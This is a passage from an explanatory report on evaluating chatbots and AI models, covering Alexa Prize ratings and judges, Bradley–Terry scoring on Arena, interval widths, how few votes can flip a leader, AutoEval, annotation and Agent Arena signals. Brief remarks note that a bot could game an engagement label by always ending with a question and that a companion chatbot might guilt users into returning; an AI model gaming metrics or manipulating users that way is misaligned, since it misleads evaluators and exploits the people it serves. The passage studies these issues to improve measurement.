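Frequent users ranked the socialbots in much the same order as users overall. They gave an average of 2.8, compared with 3.0 for all users, but the two groups' averages for each socialbot had a correlation of 0.93. The lower ratings are consistent with more settled expectations, though they could also mean that frequent users had come to enjoy the chats less. Neither explanation would affect the ranking if it lowered every socialbot's score equally.

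Averaging only frequent users' ratings leaves a smaller and more unusual group of raters. In the semifinals, someone who asked for a second conversation had only a one-in-15 chance of getting the same bot again. Cervone and colleagues report that 5.25 per cent of Roving Mind's users had more than one conversation with it. The average also excludes people who disliked their first chat and never tried another. It suits an organiser who wants to know how regular users judge the competitors, but it is a bad estimate of what the whole public thinks, and it still misses regular users who don't leave a rating.

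### Learning a comparison model

Liang and colleagues tried to clean up the ratings themselves. They trained a model to pick the better of two conversations, in three stages:

1. The model learned to distinguish real conversations from copies in which the researchers had replaced one turn with a random one. This taught it what a conversation that flows normally looks like, without using any ratings.
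2. The researchers replaced each rating with the average rating of the most similar conversations, so that one eccentric user had less influence. They trained the model on pairs with these smoothed ratings.
3. They estimated how much each user's rating helped or harmed the model, removed the ones that appeared to be noise, and trained it again.

The model chose the same conversation as the experts in 89.2 per cent of the pairs it had not seen. That is far better than the star ratings, which contradicted the experts in about a third of pairs.

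The test used the experts' preferences as the right answer, so the model may have learned to discard ratings from ordinary users whose tastes differed from the experts'. The test also left out pairs that the experts couldn't decide on, which made the task easier. The researchers point out that a large number of noisy ratings is enough to tell which of two systems is better. Their model is for finding a bot's bad conversations so that its developers can fix them. Every conversation came from Gunrock, so an organiser who wanted to rank competitors with the model would first have to show that it scores different bots' styles fairly. The model also can't recover the opinions of people who never rated, since it learns only from those who did.

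### Adding judges for the final

In the Alexa Prize, user averages sent some teams to the final, Amazon chose the rest as "wildcards", and judges decided the result. In 2018, two of the three finalists qualified on ratings. For the wildcard, Hakkani-Tür (2018), in *Introduction to Alexa Prize 2018 Proceedings*, lists five criteria:

- ratings from Alexa customers
- ratings from Amazon's judges
- the depth and breadth of the topics covered
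- the appropriateness and accuracy of the replies
- the scientific merit of the team's paper

In 2020 and 2021 there were five finalists, three chosen by user ratings and two by Amazon.

Amazon had also looked for a way to combine such measures without ranking bots on differences that could be due to chance. In one scheme from the first contest, a bot got a point for each measure on which it came within the 95 per cent error bar of the two bots that users rated highest. This sorted the competitors into four bands rather than a strict order. The method is a sensible way to handle small gaps, but a bot just outside the error bar gets no point, and somebody still has to choose which measures to include.

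A panel of judges can score every conversation, so no ratings are missing. However, the judges are not a sample of the public. One of them in 2021 was Paul Cutsinger, Amazon's head of Alexa developer strategy. Still, judges and the public can rank bots similarly. Amazon employees who volunteered as judges in 2017 gave scores 20 per cent lower than the public's, but Ram and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the two rankings. That is good evidence that public averages can separate strong bots from weak ones. Closely ranked bots, such as those in a final, could still swap places.

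The finals changed the order. In 2020, the users' top three were the bots from the Czech Technical University, Emory University and the University of California, Davis, according to Hakkani-Tür in *Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge*. Stanford got in as a wildcard. Emory won with an average of 3.81, followed by Stanford with 3.17 and the Czech team with 3.14, according to Emory NLP's *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* (2020). A year later the Czech team was a wildcard, according to *Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge Year IV*. It won with an average of 3.28, according to Amazon Science's *Alexa Prize faculty advisors provide insights on the competition*.

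These reversals don't show that the public was wrong. The judges may have valued different things, and a final with few conversations leaves more to chance. The 2020 teams also had another period of user feedback before the final, so the judges may have talked to improved bots. Stanford's lead of 0.03 over the Czech team decided second place, but it isn't evidence that Stanford's bot was better. Even if the judges' scores for each bot had a standard deviation of 0.7, half that of the users in the example, establishing a lead that small from separate conversations would take more than 4,000 with each bot.

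An organiser who wants to use the final to check the public ranking should keep the chatbots unchanged between the two rounds. Each judge should also talk to every finalist, so that a harsh judge lowers all the scores equally.

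## Turning pairwise votes into a ranking

An organiser can average star ratings, but a pairwise vote contains no score to average. The simplest summary is the percentage of battles each AI model has won, but that percentage depends on the opponents. A model that wins 55 per cent of its battles against strong rivals may be better than one that wins 70 per cent against weak ones. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It estimates every competitor's strength from all the battles together, so it accounts for who played whom.

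### One strength per competitor

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a positive number π, its strength. The chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

If A's strength, π_A, is 3 and B's, π_B, is 2, A should win 60 per cent of their battles. The odds, meaning A's chance of winning divided by B's, are π_A / π_B = 1.5.

Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the strength, θ = ln π, because the chance then depends only on a difference:

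P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Arena stretches θ to match the scale of Elo, the rating system for chess players, on which 400 points mean odds of ten to one. One unit of θ is 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points, and the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(score_A − score_B)/400)

| Score gap | Chance that the higher-scoring model wins |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 50.3% |
| 10 points | 51.4% |
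| 30 points | 54.3% |
| 70 points | 60% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

Adding 500 points to every score would change none of these chances, so the host has to fix the level of the scale by convention. Arena does so by giving one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of exactly 1,114, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). A model with 1,514 points should therefore beat Mixtral ten times for every loss, but its score doesn't show whether its answers are good.

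To find the strengths, the host looks for the values that make the actual votes most likely. Suppose that A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A and C never meet. If the votes are independent, the likelihood of this record is

L = p_AB^60 × (1 − p_AB)^40 × p_BC^60 × (1 − p_BC)^40

where p_AB is the chance that A beats B. Computers maximise the logarithm of L, which turns the product into a sum with one term per vote. Here L is largest when both chances equal the observed 0.6. The odds are then 1.5 for each pair, and each gap is 400 × log10(1.5), or about 70 points. If C has 1,000 points, B has 1,070 and A has 1,141.

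These scores also predict how A would do against C, even though no battle between them took place. The odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A should win 2.25 / 3.25 = 69 per cent of the time. This is how a leaderboard can rank 427 models without collecting enough votes on each of the 90,951 possible pairs.

### When one number is not enough

Now suppose that A and C do meet 100 times, and C wins 60 of the battles. A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, and no three scores can reproduce that pattern. The fitted scores make each bot's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. All three bots have won 100 of their 200 battles, so they get the same score. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts 50 per cent for every pair, although the true win rate is 60 per cent for one bot in each pair. Collecting more votes would make the scores more precise but would not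 correct these predictions.

Such a cycle can arise even when every voter is rational. If a third of visitors rank the bots A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

In a cycle, the ranking also depends on how often the host matches each pair. If A and B met 300 times instead of 100, with A still winning 60 per cent, A's fitted score would be 20 points above C's and B's would be 20 points below it. A would rank first only because it had faced B, which it usually beats, more often. A company choosing between two models should therefore look at the results of their direct battles, if there are enough, as well as their overall scores.

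### Ties and "both bad" votes

The basic formula allows only wins and losses, but Arena's visitors can also vote for a tie or say that both answers are bad. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena handles this by counting a win as two wins and a tie as one win and one loss. A tie is therefore worth half a win to each side, and the win probabilities calculated from the scores include those half-wins.

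How the host counts ties affects the size of the gaps between models. Suppose A wins 45 of 100 battles against B, loses 25 and ties 30. If the host counts each tie as half a win, A scores 60 per cent and leads by 70 rating points. If the host discards the ties, A wins 45 of 70, or 64 per cent, and leads by 102 points. The second method uses only the battles in which visitors saw a difference, so it ignores how often they saw none.

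The effect is visible on Arena. One version of its text leaderboard from November 2026 appears to leave out ties and has about a quarter fewer votes than the standard version. In that version, the leading model has 1,550 points and the fourth-placed model has 1,526, a gap of 24. The same two models are 19 points apart in the standard version.

Arena apparently counts "both bad" votes as ties, since its discussion of the voting data says that a tie may mean two answers were similarly strong or similarly weak. A "both bad" vote would then pull the two models' scores slightly closer together, or leave them unchanged if they are equal, but it couldn't show that both models failed. If every model gave useless answers to some kind of request, visitors could report this thousands of times and the scores would only move closer together.

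### Elo updates and a single fit

People often call Arena's scores "Elo scores", and Chatbot Arena did once use the Elo system, as the University of Michigan (2025) notes. Elo uses the same formula to turn a gap into a chance of winning, but it updates the scores after every game:

new score = old score + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K limits how far one game can move a score. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000 and K is 32. If A wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points and B loses 16. If B wins the next game, A drops to 998.5 and B rises to 1,001.5. If B had won first and A second, A would have finished 3 points ahead instead of 3 behind, still with one win each.

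Giving recent games more weight makes more sense for chess players, who improve and decline, than for an AI model that stays the same from one month to the next. Arena now fits one set of Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes at once. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* that this gives every comparison equal weight regardless of when it took place, on the assumption that the models don't change. If a provider alters a model, the old votes apply to a version that no longer exists, and Arena can leave them out. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four of its leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

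A single fit is also easier to extend. The host can add terms for circumstances that influence a vote but have nothing to do with a model's strength:

ln(odds that A wins) = θ_A − θ_B + effect of circumstances

In 2026 Arena began to turn a tenth of its ordinary chats with a single model into battles between two randomly drawn models. In these battles visitors tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had been talking to before. Arena added a term to correct for each bias, and since 12 May it has counted these votes in the ranking. If the model on the left won 52 per cent of battles between equal models, its position would be worth 14 points, more than the gap between most neighbours near the top of the table. Arena adjusts for the length and formatting of answers in the same way.

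### Drawing pairs and measuring uncertainty

Arena used to calculate its confidence intervals with the bootstrap, a method that imitates repeating the whole contest. A computer draws votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original. It then fits the scores again, and repeats the process many times. A model's interval is the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of its scores. By the time LMArena published its current ranking code, it had replaced the bootstrap with a faster, direct formula.

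Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, use a simple approximation that shows what makes an interval narrow. Each battle contributes an amount of information equal to p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that one side wins. The standard error of a model's θ is roughly

1 / √(sum of p × (1 − p) over all its battles)

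An even battle contributes 0.25. If all of a model's n battles were even, the standard error would be 2 / √n, and the 95 per cent interval would be about ±680 / √n points. With 4,273 votes that is ±10, which matches what Arena reported in November 2026 for a model with that many votes. For a model with 84,375 votes, the approximation gives ±2.3, while Arena reported ±3. We should expect some difference, because real battles are often uneven and the opponents' scores are uncertain too.

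A battle that one side should win 90 per cent of the time contributes only 0.09, so the host learns nearly three times as much from an even battle. Arena is more likely to draw pairs whose outcome is still uncertain. Oyarhoseini and colleagues simulated adding 12 battles for a chosen model in several datasets. Choosing pairs at random hardly narrowed the model's interval. Choosing them with an Arena-style method narrowed it more, and choosing each pair by its calculated effect on the interval narrowed it most on average. Even so, 12 battles narrowed the interval by less than 1 per cent.

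Models therefore meet different opponents and receive very different numbers of votes, which also depend on how Arena treats their providers. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, uneven matchups make some scores less precise but don't favour any model. In a cycle like the one above, uneven matchups can change the ranking. LMArena's code also reweights the votes so that models with fewer battles are treated fairly.

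Like the intervals for star ratings, these intervals account only for chance variation and assume that the votes are independent. Huang and colleagues note that one person may vote many times on Arena and that similar people may write similar prompts, so independence is doubtful there.

### Reading the leaderboard

This was the top of Arena's text leaderboard in mid-November 2026. The names come from the 18 November edition, described by Arena (2026), and the words in brackets are the models' settings.

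| Rank | Model | Provider | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Google | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder (max) | Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 (high) | Anthropic | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
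| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | Anthropic | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Anthropic | 1,502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 3–14 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 (high) | Anthropic | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 3–14 |

The gaps between models are small. Carbon leads Argon by 4 points, so it should win about 506 of every 1,000 battles between them. The first model leads the eighth by 25 points and should beat it only 54 per cent of the time. A customer who cares about price or speed could reasonably choose any of the eight.

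Carbon's lead is also uncertain. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the interval for the difference is 4 ± √(10² + 5²), or from −7 to 15 points, so Argon could be the better model. Each model would need about 58,000 votes for the interval around a measured 4-point gap to exclude zero.

The last column saves readers some of this arithmetic. Arena calculates the two ends of the rank spread as follows:

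- The best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above this model's interval.
- The worst possible rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limits are above this model's lower limit.

Carbon's lower limit is 1,516. Argon's upper limit is 1,527 and Muse Wonder's is 1,517, so both could be ahead of Carbon. Claude Opus 5.5's upper limit is only 1,513, so Carbon can't be lower than third. Carbon and Argon have the same rank spread and are best read as sharing first place, with Muse Wonder a less likely contender. Rank spreads can be very wide further down the list. One model from the research institute Ai2 had only 819 votes and a score of 1,321 ± 21, so its rank could be anywhere from 225th to 295th.

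Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. This is a sensible warning for close neighbours, but it can also tie models whose score intervals don't overlap. Carbon's rank spread ends at 3 and Opus 5.5's begins at 3, so they count as tied, even though the interval for the 19-point gap between their scores runs from about 7 to 31. The scores and their intervals are therefore a better way to compare two particular models. Reading the whole table calls for more caution, because about 21 of its 427 intervals, at the 95 per cent level, will miss the true score by chance.

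The leader's rank is especially doubtful, because whichever model comes first out of several hundred has probably been lucky as well as strong, and Carbon had the fewest votes of the eight. New models can also change the top rankings within days. Google's Gemini 4 Neon was third on 18 November with 1,518 points. Four days later it had 1,512, level with Muse Wonder, but Arena then listed it at a different setting, so the two scores may not be for exactly the same model.

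By 22 November the text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes on 427 models, according to Arena (2026). That is far fewer than the 82 million votes Arena had counted across its whole site by June.

An overall score also averages over everything that visitors ask. Arena's (2026) ranking for software and IT prompts alone, from the same day, rests on 3.1 million votes. Carbon leads Argon by 7 points overall but by 1 point on software. Claude Opus 5.5 falls from fifth to ninth, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which is not in the overall top 15, comes eleventh. Scores aren't comparable between the two tables, so Carbon's 1,549 points on software and 1,527 overall don't show that it is better at software than at other things.

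### How few votes can change the leader

Huang and colleagues used 57,477 votes from Arena's early years to test how much the order at the top depends on a few votes. Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much removing each vote would change the gap between two models. They then removed the most influential votes and fitted the scores again to confirm the result.

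Removing two votes moved OpenAI's GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, past a later version of GPT-4. Both votes were defeats by much weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Such defeats have a large effect because more surprising results pull harder on the scores. If the scores give a model a 95 per cent chance of winning, a defeat pulls its score down almost twice as hard as a defeat in an even battle.

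The researchers applied the same test to other leaderboards and, for comparison, to basketball results:

| Data | Votes or games | Removals that changed the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 |

MT-bench, the most stable of these, uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judgments. Huang and colleagues think the questions and the experts explain its stability. But it compares only six models, and the scores of so few models can be much further apart than those of the top few of 64. The basketball figure suggests that the problem comes from close competition as much as from careless voters.

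The result is less alarming than "two votes out of 57,477" sounds, because they have to be exactly the right two votes. When the researchers removed 1 per cent of the votes at random, about 575 of them, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1 per cent, it stayed first 97 per cent of the time. A lead that two votes can erase was also never a real lead, since the table had to put some model first.

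A ranking that takes the intervals into account is a better test of the conclusions. In that ranking, removing 29 votes, still only one in 2,000, changed the set of models sharing first place. This doesn't contradict the intervals, which estimate how much the scores would vary with a different random sample of similar votes, not how much they would change if somebody deliberately removed the most influential ones.

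The percentage of all votes is a poor measure of fragility, because most votes involve neither of the top two models. On the current leaderboard, a rough estimate using the approximation for the intervals is that removing one of Carbon's wins in an even battle would lower its score by about 0.08 points, so removing about 50 would erase its 4-point lead. Those 50 wins are more than 1 per cent of Carbon's own votes, but only about one in 180,000 of all votes on the leaderboard.

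Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the analysis to adding and reversing votes, using the same 57,477 votes. Reversing 3 votes changed the leader, as did adding 9 or removing 5. Huang and colleagues had needed only 2 removals. The counts differ because neither search tries every combination, so each count is an upper limit on the number of changes needed. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the lower-ranked model's whole interval to be above the other model's, they needed 13 times as many changes on average across the seven datasets.

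Removing a whole model, as happens when a host retires one, can also change the ranking. In one test, taking out the most influential model and all its battles, 6.2 per cent of the data, changed the positions of 28 of the remaining models. Some moved by as many as 10 places, and five of the top ten places went to different models. Many pairs of models are compared mainly through shared opponents, so removing an opponent that links many pairs weakens many comparisons. A host should recalculate the ranking without a model before retiring it, and tell readers if the order changes.

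Someone who wanted to rig the leaderboard could use the same calculations to choose which votes to cast, but a host can also use them to spot fragile rankings. Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest that if a few comparisons decide an important place, the host could delay the update or collect more votes on the models concerned. Huang and colleagues propose asking visitors how confident they are in their choice, and the fit could then give less weight to hesitant votes.

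### AutoEval scores for new models

A new model has no votes on the day of its release, when interest in its rank is greatest. On 30 July 2026, Arena (2026) introduced AutoEval, which supplies a provisional score within an hour. It relies on a reward model, a program that Arena trained on millions of its visitors' votes to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model gives each answer a number r. AutoEval then works in four steps:

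1. It takes a sample of real prompts from the site, along with the answers that existing models gave.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a fractional vote, e^r_A / (e^r_A + e^r_B). This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, applied to two answers instead of two models. A vote of 0.7 means that the reward model expects 70 per cent of visitors to prefer answer A.
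4. Arena combines these votes with the human votes on other models and fits the scores as usual.

Arena tested the method by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and using it to score more than 40 models released later. The rank correlation between the automatic and human scores was above 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90 per cent of the time when they were really more than 10 points apart, and every time when the gap was more than 15 points. The reward model also predicted individual votes 8 to 10 per cent more accurately than general-purpose AI judges such as GPT-5.

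These are good results for a provisional score, but the rank correlation makes the method look better than it is. Arena's scores range over hundreds of points, and swapping neighbours in a long list barely changes the correlation. Only one of the seven gaps between neighbours in the November table was larger than 10 points. AutoEval can show on the first day that a model belongs near the top, but it can't reliably show which model is first. Arena says human votes can't separate models within 5 points of each other either.

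Collecting more automatic votes wouldn't solve this. If the reward model scores a new style of answer too low, it will do so on prompt after prompt, and the error won't average out. The model was trained on past visitors' preferences, and Arena lists changing preferences among the difficulties of training it. Arena labels these scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough human votes have come in, so a company choosing between two closely ranked models should wait until the label is gone.

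## Using transcripts, annotated samples and usage logs

AutoEval works because Arena kept the requests and answers from earlier battles. Verdicts are only a small part of what a contest collects. The average Alexa Prize conversation had 12 turns, each made up of a user's message and the bot's reply, so it produced 24 messages and at most one star rating. The messages can show why a bot scored badly, and usage logs cover people who never gave a verdict. But before anyone can use these records to evaluate a bot, somebody has to decide what counts as a good reply or a good session.

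### What organisers release

Gontier and colleagues trained their bot on 8,902 voted messages from the published ConvAI dialogues. They first removed empty and one-sided conversations, along with every message that nobody had voted on. Each remaining record contains the news article, the conversation so far, one message, and a vote of 1 or 0 on that message, but not the final score for the whole dialogue.

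Few of the conversations in this dataset involved a chatbot, and people also voted on each other's messages, so it contains less about chatbots than one might expect. It covers 1,750 articles, with about five voted messages per article. It can help a program learn what people like in a reply, but it contains too little data to compare the competitors.

Arena's log from August 2024 is much larger, and it contains no text at all. LMSYS released it so that others could reproduce the leaderboard. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe its 1,799,991 battles, which run from April 2023 to August 2024. Each record contains:

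- the two models, the vote and the time
- a scrambled code for the voter
- the language of the prompt and the number of turns
- the length of the prompt and of both answers
- flags for code, mathematics and refusals
- seven tags for the difficulty of the prompt, such as whether it needs specialist knowledge or creativity

A language model assigned the difficulty tags afterwards, using the same written criteria for every prompt. A researcher can therefore compare votes on difficult prompts, or on prompts in German, without reading the prompts. But without the text, outside researchers can't check whether a tag is right or whether the winning answer was true.

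Researchers can use the voter code to follow people over time. Chen and colleagues found 24,508 codes that appeared over at least a month. LMSYS derived the codes from network addresses, so they only roughly correspond to people. Coworkers in one office may share a code, and someone who votes at home and on a phone may have two.

In April 2026 Arena also published the entire history of its leaderboards, covering 10 arenas and hundreds of models (Arena, 2026). This history is useful for following a model's score over time, but recalculating the score would require the votes.

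### Privacy and consent

Transcripts are harder to release than votes, because people type in names, medical details and their employers' documents. Removing the names may not be enough if the rest of the conversation describes someone recognisable. Amazon kept control over who read its conversations by giving them only to the competing teams.

Scrambling a voter's internet address doesn't make the voter anonymous if the host uses a known function and adds no secret value. IPv4, the older type of address, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so anyone can run them all through the same function and look for a match.

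Consent is a bigger problem with agents. Arena says users of its Agent Mode have been able to connect their Gmail, calendar and Google Drive accounts since October 2026. A session may then include emails from people who have never visited the site, and the user can't consent to sharing those emails on their behalf.

An organiser who wants to publish transcripts should say so before the conversation starts, because they usually can't contact anonymous visitors afterwards. If this notice would put off too many people, a log like the one from 2024 is a reasonable compromise. The organiser can label the text privately and publish only the labels, ideally after a second person checks a random sample.

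### Labelling replies

The simplest label marks a reply as acceptable or not. From Amazon's labels, Venkatesh and colleagues calculated each socialbot's response error rate:

response error rate = number of incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate replies / total number of replies

Suppose a bot makes errors in 20 per cent of its replies, independently of one another. The chance that a 12-turn conversation contains no error is 0.8^12, or about 7 per cent, so a rate that sounds tolerable for a single reply can mean that nearly every user sees an error. Halving the error rate raises the chance of an error-free conversation to 28 per cent.

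Annotators need a rule for borderline cases. If a user asks what the bot thinks of the Mars mission, a reply about space exploration that gives no opinion is related to the question but doesn't answer it. Venkatesh and colleagues call such a reply weakly coherent. Counting these replies as errors makes the error rate much higher, so rates from two contests are comparable only if their annotators followed the same rule.

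Error rates also say nothing about whether a correct reply was dull. Yi, Goel and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators*, had more than 15,000 randomly chosen Alexa Prize conversations annotated for both coherence and engagement, about 160,000 turns in all. Asking workers to measure these qualities directly took too long, so the researchers used four statements that a worker could answer with yes or no. Workers on Mechanical Turk read the conversation up to each reply and then judged whether:

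1. the reply was comprehensible
2. it was on topic
3. it was interesting, meaning that it contained something new and relevant
4. they wanted to continue the conversation

The first two answers measured coherence and the last two measured engagement. Workers found 80 per cent of replies comprehensible, but only 45 per cent on topic and 16 per cent interesting. A team could not have learned from star ratings alone that its bot's replies were mostly comprehensible but rarely interesting.

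The fourth statement is less informative than it sounds. Workers said yes to it for 71 per cent of replies, far more than they found interesting. Their instructions were to look for a natural way to continue, such as a question from the bot, so a bot could do well on this label by ending every reply with a question. The ConvAI2 annotators, however, complained about a bot that asked too many questions.

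### Training a program to do the labelling

Labelling 160,000 turns by hand is expensive, so Yi and colleagues trained a program to predict the four answers. Its input included the reply, the previous five turns, the topic, and the overlap between names in the user's message and names in the reply. The table compares the program with a trivial rule that always gives the more common answer:

| Statement | Workers who said yes | Accuracy of the trivial rule | Accuracy of the program | Matthews correlation |
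|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | 80% | 80% | 84% | 0.37 |
| On topic | 45% | 55% | 64% | 0.29 |
| Interesting | 16% | 84% | 83% | 0.12 |
| Want to continue | 71% | 71% | 75% | 0.32 |

The accuracy of 83 per cent for interesting replies is slightly worse than the 84 per cent that a rule calling every reply uninteresting would achieve. The Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions that carry no information, takes this imbalance into account. By this measure, all four results are weak and the one for interest is close to useless.

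A program this inaccurate shouldn't be used to judge individual replies. It might still help to compare bots over thousands of replies, as noisy star ratings do, if it makes the same kinds of mistake with each bot. An organiser can test this by having people label a few hundred replies from each bot and checking whether the program is equally accurate on all of them. Yi and colleagues used the program for a different purpose, to help a bot choose among 15 candidate replies, where even a small improvement on guessing helps.

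Individual star ratings are also hard to predict, as Amazon found, because no transcript contains the user's mood and expectations.

### Counting topics

Some labels describe a whole conversation, or all of a bot's conversations. In *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots*, Guo, Metallinou and colleagues (2018) measured how long Alexa Prize socialbots could stay on a topic and how many topics they could handle. They defined a *sub-conversation* as at least two consecutive turns on one topic. A conversation's *depth* is the average length of its sub-conversations, and its *breadth* is the number of different topics they cover.

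In one of their examples, a user and a bot spend three turns on music and Bob Dylan. The user then asks to talk about politics, and the bot offers the latest news about Donald Trump. The depth is 3, and the breadth is 1 because a single turn on politics doesn't count as a sub-conversation. This rule is sensible because a bot that answers every request to change the subject with one headline can't hold a conversation on many subjects.

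To measure breadth across a whole contest, Venkatesh and colleagues used entropy, which is higher when a bot's conversations are spread more evenly over topics. If p is the proportion of conversations on each topic,

entropy = −Σ p × log2(p)

A bot that divides its conversations equally among five topics has an entropy of 2.32. If 80 per cent are about films and 5 per cent about each of the other four topics, the entropy is 1.12. Venkatesh and colleagues also checked whether a bot's ratings varied between topics, because a bot may hold conversations about politics but handle them badly.

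A program assigned the topics, and its mistakes affect the results. It chose the right one of 26 topics for 82.4 per cent of test questions. If its errors were independent, it would classify all six messages of a three-turn exchange correctly only 31 per cent of the time. Many long sub-conversations would then appear to be several short ones, or disappear. Its accuracy on real conversations may also differ, because it was trained mainly on questions, while people also greet a socialbot, agree with it and give opinions.

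Guo and colleagues found that bots with longer sub-conversations tended to get better ratings. Their count of different keywords is more valuable because it reveals a fault that ratings mostly don't reflect. A bot might bring up the film *Dunkirk* in every conversation about movies. Someone who talks to it only once, as most users did, has no reason to mind. The repetition becomes obvious only when somebody compares thousands of transcripts, but it would annoy regular users.

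### What length and return visits mean

Conversation length is the easiest thing to measure in a usage log, and it is available for every session. According to Gontier and colleagues, Amazon broke ties in the first Alexa Prize in favor of the socialbot with the longer average conversation. The reasoning is that nobody has to keep talking to a socialbot, so people who stay are probably enjoying themselves.

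Users may also have long conversations because they have to repeat themselves to be understood. Suppose a user wants to say six things and the bot misunderstands a third of all messages. If the user repeats each one until the bot understands, the conversation takes nine turns on average instead of six, so the bot's mistakes make it 50 per cent longer. Venkatesh and colleagues checked a random sample of conversations for this effect and concluded that it was negligible. Their check is reassuring about the 2017 contest as a whole, but it doesn't rule out a larger effect for one or two bots, which could distort a ranking.

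A long session with an agent is often a bad sign, because a person who wants a spreadsheet fixed would like it fixed in one turn. Arena found that some models with low list prices are expensive in practice, partly because they take more steps and partly because users need more turns to be satisfied.

Return visits can also mislead because a person may open the same app every evening out of habit, whatever they thought of yesterday's conversation. Random assignment can separate habit from the bot's effect. Suppose 10,000 newcomers get bot A first and 10,000 get bot B, and 20 per cent of the first group and 17 per cent of the second come back within a week. People who form habits easily should be about equally common in both groups, so the difference of 3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about ±1.1 points, comes from the bots.

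A comparison of bots' return rates has to include everyone who was assigned a bot, even people who left after one turn. It also has to count returns to the contest rather than to the same bot, because the host chooses the next bot at random. The return rate measures only whether people come back, so a companion chatbot that makes users feel guilty about leaving might have a high one.

An organiser should read some of each competitor's longest sessions before ranking bots by either measure. If one bot's long sessions are full of repeated requests, its average session length is not evidence of interest.

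### How Agent Arena scores a session

Agent Arena, which Arena launched in June 2026, ranks models mainly by what happens during a session. Visitors bring their own work to Agent Mode, and in one week they gave it 160,480 tasks. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5 per cent. That week the agents made about 2 million tool calls for actions such as running commands, writing files and searching the web.

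There is no second answer to compare. Arena assigns each session a model at random and calculates five signals from the record:

| Signal | What Arena looks for |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove" |
| Praise vs. complaint | whether messages praising the work outnumber complaints |
| Steerability | whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it |
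| Bash recovery | how many further commands the agent needs after a command fails through its own fault, with a penalty for giving up |
| Tool hallucination | whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist |

(Bash is a program for controlling a computer with typed commands.)

The first signal is an ordinary user verdict, which is missing whenever the user doesn't click. The last two come from the computer's records, so they don't depend on users giving feedback. But an agent can run fifty commands without an error and still produce the wrong spreadsheet.

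Steerability and bash recovery scores can mislead if they leave out tasks without a correction. Random assignment gives every model similar tasks, but a correction occurs only after a mistake, and good models make fewer mistakes. Suppose two models each get 1,000 tasks. Model A needs correcting on 50 hard ones and fixes half of them, for a score of 50 per cent. Model B does equally well on those 50 but also needs correcting on 150 easy tasks, of which it fixes 135. Its score is (25 + 135) / 200 = 80 per cent, so B looks far more steerable because it made mistakes on easy tasks. A safer measure would be the proportion of all tasks that end with an unresolved mistake, which is 2.5 per cent for A and 4 per cent for B.

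### From sessions to effects

Arena reports each model's result as an effect, the difference between its average outcome and that of a model drawn evenly from the whole list:

effect of model A = average outcome with A − average outcome with a random model

If three models have success rates of 70, 60 and 50 per cent, a model chosen at random succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The models' effects are +10, 0 and −10 points relative to that average.

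The calculation needs weights because models may get unequal traffic. Suppose the three models had 800, 100 and 100 sessions. The plain average over all sessions would be (560 + 60 + 50) / 1,000 = 67 per cent, which would change the effects to +3, −7 and −17. The best model would look only slightly better than average because most of the sessions in the average were its own.

A self-normalised estimator, the type Arena uses, corrects this by giving each session a weight and dividing by the sum of the weights:

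estimated average = Σ (weight × outcome) / Σ weight

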